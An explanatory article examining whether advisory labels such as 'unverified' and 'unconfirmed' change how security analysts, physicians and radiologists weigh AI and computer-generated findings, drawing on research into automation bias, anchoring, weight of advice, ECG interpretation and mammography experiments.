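# Do "advisory only" labels change how people weigh AI-generated findings?

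## What an advisory label claims and how its effect is measured

An advisory label is wording attached to a computer's finding to warn the reader that the finding is unconfirmed, may be wrong, or must not settle a decision alone. Common versions are "advisory only", "unverified" and "lead only". Hospitals, police forces and security teams use such labels where software produces a finding, score, flag or verdict about a case (a *machine-generated diagnostic*) and a person (the *reviewer*) makes or approves the decision. The labels are meant to make reviewers rely on the diagnostic less than they would on an established fact, and look at the evidence before they act. Experiments can show whether reviewers do this if they measure the right outcomes.

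Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email to their company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines security alerts and decides which to investigate. The analyst who opens it sees this line above the message: "Malicious. AI-generated verdict, unverified, for analyst guidance only." To her, the email looks like an ordinary supplier invoice. She has to decide whether to block the sender or close the ticket.

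### Origin, checking and permitted use

Besides the verdict, the line gives three pieces of information. "AI-generated" identifies where the verdict came from. "Unverified" means that no person has checked it yet. "For analyst guidance only" means that the analyst may consider the verdict but nobody may block a sender based on it alone. Labels often combine these, but one can be true without the others. A colleague's hunch, for example, is unverified even though no AI was involved. Company rules may also bar anyone from acting on an AI verdict without further evidence, even after a senior analyst has checked it and found it sound.

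The analyst can't tell from the label how often such verdicts are right. She needs to know what share of the emails the system calls malicious are malicious (the positive predictive value), and how that compares with her own record on similar emails. The same label would be true of a system that is right 95 times in 100 and one that is right 20 times in 100. The word "unverified" suggests that someone thought the verdict needed a check, but she has no way to know how much weight to give that.

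There is a further problem if the same line sits above every verdict. Wording that never changes cannot separate the good verdicts from the bad ones. At most it can help indirectly, by sending the analyst off to inspect the sender's address and the links. (A *confidence display*, a number or phrase showing how sure the system is of one particular output, at least varies from case to case.)

An analyst may not be able to learn how reliable the system is just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI chat assistant and could change their answers. During the conversations that built up its track record, the assistant was instructed to argue for the correct answer always, half the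 time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the assistant that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Five conversations make a short track record, and the questions were hard (students in a trial run got 47% right with two options to choose from). But an analyst who closes tickets without ever learning which emails were attacks also lacks feedback, and an advisory label doesn't provide it.

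### Why reviewers follow findings they have reason to doubt

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system despite available evidence that it is wrong, either by following its suggestion or by missing what it did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. A label on a flag can affect only the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion, because if the system passes a malicious email as clean, it shows no flag to label.

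The other error is following a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software-assisted reading of tissue samples, describes a strict measure of this error that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts "negative consultations", cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This requires a record of the person's first judgment. Without one, nobody can tell whether the system misled the reviewer or whether she would have made the same mistake unaided.

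*Anchoring* occurs when a number or verdict that people see early influences their later judgment, even when they know it is unreliable. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to produce a number, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was larger or smaller than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who got a larger number gave larger estimates, though no one had any reason to think the wheel was informative.

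The difference between these two biases matters for labels. An analyst may follow a verdict because she overestimates the software's accuracy, and the word "unverified" directly addresses that mistake. Anchoring can occur even if she doesn't trust the source, so a warning about the source may leave much of it in place.

*Habituation* is the fading of attention to a warning that a person sees repeatedly. A research abstract quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes an experiment in which researchers simultaneously recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell over the week and partly recovered. Habituation can also spill over from ordinary notifications to a new security warning, which is a problem for any label that looks like the rest of the screen. An experiment that shows each participant a handful of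 labelled findings in one sitting will detect little of this, whereas a SOC analyst may see the label hundreds of times.

### The steps between a warning and a changed decision

Research on product and workplace warnings offers a way to find out why a label has no effect. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the message, understand it, hold beliefs and attitudes that fit it, feel motivated to comply, and then act. *A Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* adds that processing can stop at any of these stages.

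The label can fail to affect the analyst's decision at any of these steps. She may not notice a grey line above the message, or she may take "unverified" to mean that a check is under way. She may understand the label but dismiss it as legal boilerplate with no bearing on this email. Or she may believe it but have forty tickets left and no time to act on it.

Depending on what readers believe, a warning can even increase their confidence. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. Some respondents took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information because of it. The sample is small and the remarks are anecdotal, so they show only that some people read a disclaimer this way. Respondents rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion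 at 3.40 out of 5 when it appeared in bold at the end of the passage, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so asking people how much a label affected them is clearly a poor substitute for observing what they decide.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, an effective warning has a signal word to catch attention, a description of the hazard, an account of the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding them. They prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to a vague mention of injury. "Advisory only" has something like a signal word but lacks the other three parts. A fuller label for the analyst might read: "This system often mistakes supplier invoices for fraud. Blocking a genuine supplier delays payment. Check the sender's domain first." Whether this would work better needs testing, and most of the evidence behind the guidelines concerns physical hazards.

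Advisory labels differ from warnings about physical hazards because a stronger response is not always better. When a chemical container tells workers to wear gloves, more compliance is better, and researchers can measure it by counting the workers who wear them. An analyst who responded to an "unverified" label by ignoring every verdict would be taking the warning very seriously, but would lose the correct verdicts along with the mistaken ones.

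### Advice that people knew to be useless

A reader may notice, understand and believe the label and still give the finding as much weight. Psychologists have tested an extreme version of this situation with the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an estimate from another person or a program, and then gives a final answer. People usually stay too close to their own first estimate and use the advice less than its quality warrants.

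In a dissertation at Göttingen, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "the overuse of invalid advice"), Thomas Schultze (2010) gave judges numbers and told them that a computer had generated the numbers at random and that they had no validity. The judges still gave the numbers some weight. Schultze traced this partly to judges misperceiving how valid the numbers were, and partly to the way people test a suggestion. Someone who sees the number 80 considers whether the answer could be about 80, and so recalls facts that would fit.

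*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) followed this up with four experiments. Judges again shifted their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. Some of that shift could have been deliberate, if a judge privately thought the advice might be worth something, but it remained when the experiments controlled for intentional use. The part of the shift due to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice.

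*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) tested the effect of wording alone by presenting the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Across four experiments, people gave the arbitrary anchor less weight, but it still influenced them. People's confidence was related to how strongly they took up advice but not to how strongly they took up arbitrary anchors, which suggests that they moved towards the anchors without regarding them as informative. Describing the source as a human or as a computer made no difference.

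That last result gives some reason to doubt that the "AI-generated" part of a label has much effect on its own. The other results bear on "unverified", a far milder description than "useless" or "arbitrary". If people cannot fully set aside a number they have good reason to think worthless, they probably cannot fully set aside one that is merely unchecked. These results may not apply as well to an analyst giving a yes-or-no verdict on an email, because they come from numerical estimates, where a person can drift slightly towards the advice without noticing. A yes-or-no verdict has no halfway point, and an analyst with the email in front of her has other evidence to consult.

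### Weight of advice

Experiments with numerical advice need a measure of how far people move, and the standard one is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer first estimates a 40% chance that an email is malicious, sees the system's estimate of 80%, and settles on 60%. The weight on the system's advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because the reviewer moved halfway to the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the reviewer's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted the system's estimate.

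Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 independent data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 39%. They also grouped the results by how the experimenters had described the adviser, for instance as a novice, another participant or an expert. The weight was 32% for descriptions that suggested poor advice, 37% for neutral ones and 48% for those that suggested good advice. The five-point gap between the first two is about the closest the general advice literature comes to an estimate of what a discouraging label might do, and it is small. It is also uncertain, because one of the paper's statistical models shows a difference between low and neutral quality, while the discussion section describes the two as no different. The comparison is also largely between separate studies, which differed in more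 than the description of the adviser.

The type of question also mattered. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with an objective answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The cases that organisations send to human reviewers are often uncertain.

The measure has known defects. Experimenters typically score a person who moves away from the advice as zero, and Bailey and colleagues point out that this biases the average towards finding that people take advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the case is dropped. Different reactions can also produce the same average. If a label led half the reviewers to ignore the advice while the rest gave it a weight of 0.8, the mean would be 0.4, the same as if everyone had given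 it a weight of 0.4.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, separately measure whether people use advice and how much weight they give it. Participants estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other people. A wide gap between the advice and their first estimate made participants more likely to use the advice, but those who used it gave it less weight.

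The biggest limitation of the weight of advice is that it doesn't measure accuracy. If the best possible estimate was 70, the reviewer who moved from 40 to 60 reduced their error from 30 points to 10. If it was 50, the error stayed at 10 points. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran into a related difficulty in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, when they asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. Advice of 250, for example, is far too low, but it would help someone whose first guess was 100 and harm someone whose first guess was 390. A label that lowers the weight of advice has made people more independent, but their estimates may be better or worse as a result.

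### Right and wrong advice, scored apart

Reliance is simpler to measure for yes-or-no decisions. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sorts these decisions by whether the AI's output was correct and whether the user accepted it. *Overreliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It takes two percentages to describe, because a reviewer can do very well on one and badly on the other. For example, someone who accepts everything follows 100% of the right advice but rejects 0% of the wrong advice.

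A made-up example shows why a single figure is not enough. Take 100 cases in which the reviewer's first judgment and the advice disagree. (Cases where they agree are left out because we can't tell whether the reviewer followed the advice.) The advice is right in 60 cases, and the first judgment is right in the other 40. Without a label, reviewers follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With a label, they become warier and follow 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice.

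| | Right advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| With the label | 42 | 28 | 70 |

The label cut overreliance by a quarter, from 16 cases to 12, but underreliance rose from 12 cases to 18, so the reviewers made two more wrong decisions overall. A researcher who looked only at cases where the advice was wrong would report a success, and one who counted only how often reviewers followed the advice would report a fall from 64 cases to 54, which could be mistaken for healthy caution.

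The result depends on how good the advice is. Write *p* for the share of disagreements in which the advice is right, *a* for the share of right advice that reviewers follow and *b* for the share of wrong advice that they follow. The share of correct decisions is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). With *p* at 0.6, each percentage point lost on right advice has to buy more than one and a half points on wrong advice, or accuracy falls. Here the trade was one for one. If the advice had been right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, the same change in behaviour would have raised the number of correct decisions from 68 to 70. So identical wording with an identical effect on reviewers can help beside a weak system and do harm beside a better one. (The sum also treats all mistakes as equally costly, which in security or medicine they rarely are.)

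In both versions the reviewers got no better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between the two rates was 40 points both before and after the label. Bo and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes relying on the AI too often or too rarely overall from being unable to tell when following it will help. A blanket warning can easily change how often reviewers follow the AI, but to widen the gap it would have to make them check more, and check well enough to catch the errors.

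Scoring reliance by outcome can count a sensible decision as overreliance, a limitation that Passi and colleagues take from work by Fok and Weld. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it makes sense for an unsure person to follow the AI, but the rare case in which the AI is wrong still counts as overreliance. Measuring reliance rates therefore requires many cases and someone who knows the correct answers. Experimenters can arrange both, but organisations that put advisory labels on live findings often lack the answers, at least until much later.

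To measure the effect of an advisory label, a study should show the same findings to comparable people with and without the label. If everyone saw the label and reviewers followed 30% of the wrong advice, the label did not prevent every error, but the rate without it might have been 40%, 30%, or lower. The study should also score right and wrong advice separately. Otherwise, a drop in reliance could mean that reviewers caught more of the system's mistakes, or that they disregarded its advice whether it was right or wrong.

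## Heart tracings printed with an unconfirmed computer reading

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. Most modern ECG machines also analyse the tracing and print a diagnosis next to it, commonly marked "Unconfirmed" until a physician approves the report. "Unconfirmed" is one of the oldest advisory labels in routine use. According to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), the company's analysis program dates from 1980, and by 1982 a bedside machine could produce a reading in under ten seconds.

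### From printout to signed report

The printed reading consists of short statements about the heart's rhythm and the shape of the waves, such as "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "inferior infarct" (heart attack damage to the lower wall of the heart). Conventional programs produce these statements by applying fixed rules to measurements of the waves. Rules broad enough to detect most heart attacks also flag some healthy people. A Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes a 37-year-old man without symptoms whose ECG at a workplace check-up received the automated diagnosis "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall", which means a heart attack in progress.

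A physician has to review the reading because the program doesn't have all the clinical information about the patient. The tracing alone can also mislead. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 heart attack patients in which about 8% had a normal first ECG. The company's registration with the US Food and Drug Administration describes the program's output as an initial interpretation that the physician may confirm, edit or delete.

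Hospitals have some choice in how the printout shows whether a physician has confirmed the reading. The manual *MAC 5000 System* describes one GE machine that can print "Unconfirmed" on the report until a physician confirms it and "Confirmed" afterwards. Alternatively, the machine can print the reviewer's name on confirmed reports and leave it off unconfirmed ones.

The physician who confirms the report usually starts with the computer's reading, which takes less effort to accept than to replace. In Niagara Health's *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing*, a guide for hospital staff, the interpretation box on the screen already contains the machine's reading, above a signature line that normally reads "Unconfirmed Report".

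Physicians may decide on treatment before a cardiologist has confirmed the computer's reading. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* (De Bie, Martignani and colleagues, 2020) describes hospitals where cardiologists assess ECGs centrally, often after a delay, while less experienced physicians rely on the computer's reading in the meantime. The cardiologist who later confirms the reading may never meet the patient.

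The label "unconfirmed", like "unverified" on a security verdict, includes no accuracy figure, and accuracy varies widely between diagnoses. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, re-examined 988 ECGs from Swedish primary care on which a program had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The program was right in 93% of its atrial fibrillation reports but only 66% of its atrial flutter reports.

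Unlike a label on a security flag, the ECG label can also appear when the program has missed something. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which a program detected 58 of 100 heart attacks of a type that needs urgent treatment. "Abnormal ECG unconfirmed" was one of the two most common statements on the tracings where it missed a heart attack. A physician who took that statement seriously would look at the tracing again, but the wording doesn't suggest a heart attack.

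Some statements contain a warning specific to the finding, such as "possibly acute" or "consider", but the rest of the printout can weaken it. De Bie and colleagues list each manufacturer's wording, and on one GE machine the cautious statement "infarct, possibly acute" triggers a separate alert for an acute heart attack, set between rows of asterisks.

### What right and wrong readings do to accuracy

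Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) tested the effect of computer readings in a randomised crossover trial with 30 internal medicine residents, who are physicians in specialist training. They had two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group of residents read set A without the computer's reading and set B with it, and the other group did the reverse. Two cardiologists decided which of the computer's readings were correct. Lindow and colleagues summarise the results:

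| Computer's reading | Residents correct without it | Residents correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct computer reading raised residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 9. If those effects stayed the same whatever the program's error rate, residents would do better on average with any program that was right more than about 38% of the time. With a program that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 12 to 13 points on average, but they would still do worse on the tracings it misread.

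This helps explain the results of the most favourable study. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, had 892 people read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement. The participants, who ranged from medical students and nurses to physicians training in cardiology, then read the same 30 ECGs in random order with the computer's report attached. Accuracy rose by 15.1% and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Every professional group became more accurate, with gains ranging from 10.9% among the cardiology trainees to 19.9% among the medical students.

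Everyone first read the tracings without the report, so familiarity with them may explain some of the improvement, and probably more of the time saving. The 15.1% is an average over all the ECGs, so it doesn't show how people did when the report was wrong. Still, the gain is large and appears in every group, and a label that made people disregard the computer could eliminate much of it.

How often physicians catch a wrong reading seems to depend heavily on the case. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) ran an experiment with simulated patients, also described by Lindow and colleagues, in which the computer got the rhythm wrong on two ECGs. Only 24% of the primary care physicians corrected the first error, and only 10% corrected the second.

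### Why treatment can change when the diagnosis does not

A wrong reading can do harm even if physicians don't adopt it as their own. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a trial with 105 residents at teaching conferences. After a brief case presentation, each resident took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted the ECG on it and chose a treatment. Everyone had the same ECG, but some handouts included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

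The computer's reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG (P = 0.62), but it did affect the treatment they recommended. Of the residents given the wrong computer reading, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%.

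One explanation is that doctors need more certainty to recommend treatment than to write a diagnosis. Suppose a resident writes "ischaemia" once she thinks it more likely than not, but recommends an invasive procedure only if she is at least 80% sure. The tracing alone leaves her 65% sure. She treats the matching computer reading as a second opinion, which takes her to 85%. She writes the same diagnosis as she would have without the computer, but now she also recommends the procedure.

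This explanation remains a conjecture because the trial didn't measure certainty. The trial used a single ECG, and the comparison among residents who saw ischaemia only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048). A study that scored only the written diagnosis would have found no significant effect, though a small difference in diagnoses is still possible. If the explanation is right, these residents interpreted the tracing and still gave weight to the computer's agreement, so a label that prompts physicians to check the tracing may not be enough unless it also reduces that weight.

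### One proposal or several

Most machines print a single conclusion. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested whether a list of possibilities would work better. Fifteen cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine, on average in their third year of postgraduate training, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, which gave 9,000 interpretations. In one phase they saw no proposed diagnosis. In another they saw one proposal, which was wrong for half of the ECGs, and could confirm it or write their own diagnosis. In the last phase they chose from four proposals, exactly one of which was right. The phases were four weeks apart, and half of the fellows did the single-proposal phase before the one without proposals.

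When shown a single proposal, the cardiology fellows accepted it 89.6% of the time if it was right and 30.7% of the time if it was wrong. The other fellows accepted 87.5% of right proposals and 42.3% of wrong ones. The difference on wrong proposals was not statistically significant, but wrong proposals clearly reduced accuracy in both groups compared with no proposal.

Wrong proposals also made cardiology fellows less confident when they reached the correct diagnosis. They rated their confidence at 7.76 out of 10, compared with 8.40 when the proposal was right. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), a further analysis of the 9,000 readings, found that a wrong proposal made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. That matters if physicians use their own doubt to decide when to ask a colleague.

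Overall accuracy was highest in the phase with four proposals, although both groups did even better on the ECGs that came with a single correct proposal. Novotny and colleagues attribute the advantage of several proposals to less anchoring. A physician with four proposals has to look for features that distinguish them, rather than only checking whether the tracing could fit one diagnosis.

The four-proposal phase had other advantages, however. The right answer was always on the list, so the fellows only had to recognise it, and a guess would have been right a quarter of the time. In the single-proposal phase, half the proposals were wrong and the fellows had to come up with the right diagnosis themselves. The four-proposal phase also came last, when everyone had already seen each ECG twice. The result is therefore good evidence that a single wrong proposal misleads people, but much weaker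 evidence that a list protects them. A fairer test would use lists from a real program, which sometimes leave out the right answer.

### What edits to the automatic report can show

Hospitals keep both the machine's reading and the physician's final version, but how often the two differ may not be a good measure of the quality of review. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the two versions for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had modified 31.3% of the reports. The rate was 42.2% in 2011–12, rose to 47.6% in 2015–16, and was 18.4% in 2023.

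These physicians deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%, but "sinus rhythm" from only 4.9%. They probably would not have deleted so selectively without looking at the tracings.

The overall rate is much harder to interpret. It depends on how often the program is wrong, how many of its errors physicians correct, and how often they alter reports that were already right. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text, so a change of phrasing counts as much as the removal of a heart attack. They also had no independent check on whether the physician or the program was right. Three invented departments show how different kinds of review can produce the same rate, close to the one at Cedars-Sinai in 2023:

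| Department | Reports with an error | Errors corrected | Right reports altered | Modification rate | Errors left per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | All | None | 18% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 60% | None | 18% | 12 |
| C | 10% | None | 20% | 18% | 10 |

The fall in the modification rate over time is ambiguous for the same reason. The newest version of the software processed none of the ECGs from 2011–12 but almost all of them by 2023. The rate may have fallen because a better program left fewer errors to correct, but physicians may also have checked less because they had become used to a program that is usually right.

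Physicians with under 15 years' experience modified 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. The least experienced may have deferred too much, or the middle group may have rewritten more reports that needed no change. Eight physicians account for half of the sample, and the researchers excluded colleagues who altered more than 95% of their reports.

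Finding out whether review catches errors requires re-reading the tracings, including those whose reports nobody changed. Lindow and colleagues did this for the two rhythm disorders in their Swedish study. Their experts found that 89 of the 988 computer readings were wrong. For 77 of these, the patient's records included the primary care physician's own interpretation. The physicians had accepted the error in 36 cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. Twelve patients started unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Their records showed no major bleeds.

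The same paper cites two hospital studies in which physicians corrected more of the errors, 76% and 85%. Expertise probably explains part of the gap. In all nine Swedish cases where a primary care physician consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis. These figures cover only overreliance, because the Swedish team did not look up how often physicians had rejected a correct reading.

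### No study varied the word "unconfirmed"

None of these studies compared readings marked "unconfirmed" with the same readings unmarked. Novotny and colleagues replaced the machine's text on the tracings with their own proposals and don't mention the mark. Tsai and colleagues, Kashou and colleagues, and the 2009 trial with a single ECG all compared a computer reading with no reading. It is unclear from their published summaries, or from the account of the experiment by Hillson and colleagues, whether the mark was on the page. If it was, it appeared only with the reading, so its effect can't be separated from the reading's. The Swedish and Los Angeles studies used records from routine care in which the mark was not a variable, and neither paper describes it.

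A hospital with a machine like the MAC 5000 could test the effect of the word "Unconfirmed" fairly cheaply, because the setting that prints it can also leave the space blank. The hospital could alternate the two options weekly, record what bedside physicians diagnose and prescribe before the cardiologist's review, and have experts re-read a sample of right and wrong computer readings from each. Physicians there would already know that a report without a name is unconfirmed, so the trial would test whether printing the word has any effect beyond that knowledge.

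## Radiologists and physicians shown wrong AI advice

Experiments in radiology come closer to testing a label than the ECG studies do, because some varied what radiologists heard about the AI while keeping its output the same. In most of these experiments, the researchers write the suggestions themselves and present them as an AI's, so they can decide in advance which ones will be wrong.

### Wrong suggestions after a run of right ones

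In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
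|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even so, the drop is very large in all three groups.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from wrong suggestions making readings worse, because the study compares mammograms shown with right and wrong suggestions rather than readings with and without the AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered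 it by about 20.

The early run of correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate a system is, and then sees it get ten answers out of ten right, should put the chance that the next is right at 11/12, or about 92% (Laplace's rule of succession). The system was right in 70% of the remaining 40 cases, so the radiologists who followed its wrong suggestions were partly making a sensible inference from a misleading sample.

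The simulation's error rate, 12 in 40 cases, was also far above that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Sánchez adds that the readings did not affect any patient. Even so, the study may not exaggerate how readily radiologists follow a given wrong suggestion, because a real system that errs less often gives them fewer chances to become suspicious. But a system with few errors would do less harm in total.

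Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used a commercial product instead. Ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts without the AI and again four weeks later with it, and changed the category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents marked 72.0% as suspicious without the AI and 82.3% with it. The low rate of change doesn't measure resistance to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the residents may have agreed with the software most of the time. The residents could also see their own first ratings, which probably made them less likely to change them.

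Experience may protect radiologists from wrong AI advice more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without the marks. Each percentage is based on 30 readings.

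In these examples the AI gave a visible suggestion, but radiologists can also miss more cancers when the AI fails to mark them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, where a label would have had nothing to qualify, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

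### Results kept in the file and results deleted

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, changed what radiologists were told about the status of the AI's output, but not the output itself. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan for each patient. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

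The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers had made up these results, and truthfully told the radiologists that the results' overall accuracy, on a common measure, was above 0.85. The results were wrong for 12 patients, with four cancers labeled normal and eight healthy patients labeled abnormal.

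In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. In another, they were told that the researchers would delete the results. In the last session, they were again told that the results would stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an image as abnormal. The figures below cover only the 12 patients for whom the AI was wrong.

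| Session | Cancers missed (4 patients) | False alarms (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did a great deal of harm in every AI session. Deleting the result instead of keeping it cut false alarms by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03), about a sixth of the increase the AI had caused. Misses fell by 6.3 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

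These results rest on few decisions. With five readers and eight patients, 5.5 points is about two readings in 40. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis, who had guessed that the experimenter might be interested in readers' behaviour and also reported being unaware of the difference between keeping and deleting. Readers could miss a sentence on a screen even more easily than an instruction that an experimenter repeats in person.

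The instruction to keep or delete is not quite an advisory label, because the radiologists learned what would happen to the AI result but not whether it was reliable or whether they could act on it alone. The study is still among the better evidence on labels, because the radiologists saw identical output under two descriptions. In all the AI sessions, they did better than without AI on the patients for whom the AI was right. The article's main results don't show whether deletion also made them reject more of this correct advice, which would have offset some of the benefit.

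The box had a larger effect, reducing misses from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), even though the missed cancers had no box because the AI had called those images normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images, leaving them more attention for these. Practice could also explain the reduction, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each X-ray three times.

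Explanations that point to the image can also make wrong advice more convincing. RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a chest X-ray experiment comparing local explanations, which concern the individual image, with global ones, which concern how the system works. Physicians given local explanations were more accurate when the advice was right (92.8% against 85.3%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (23.6% against 26.1%). They also tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

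### Disagreeing with an AI on the record

Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists think it is legally safer to agree with the AI when its result is on file. If a patient sues over a missed cancer, the patient's lawyers may be able to show that the radiologist overruled the AI's flag. The study did not test this explanation, and the radiologists in it faced no legal risk.

Such a worry could change decisions. Suppose a radiologist regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. She should then order the scan whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 10. If the AI's flag will stay in the file, a lawsuit over a missed cancer would be harder to defend. Suppose this makes a miss 18 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Her threshold drops to 1 in 19, or about 5%, and she orders scans for patients she would otherwise not have scanned, even if she has no more confidence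 in the AI than before.

The legal explanation predicts more false alarms when the AI's result stays on file. It gives less reason to expect more misses, because a radiologist who orders a scan after the AI labels the image normal takes little legal risk. In the experiment, the two kinds of error changed by similar amounts, so the results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

Sánchez explains that negligence in malpractice law means departing from the customary standard of care, and that there is no settled custom yet for using AI. A physician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

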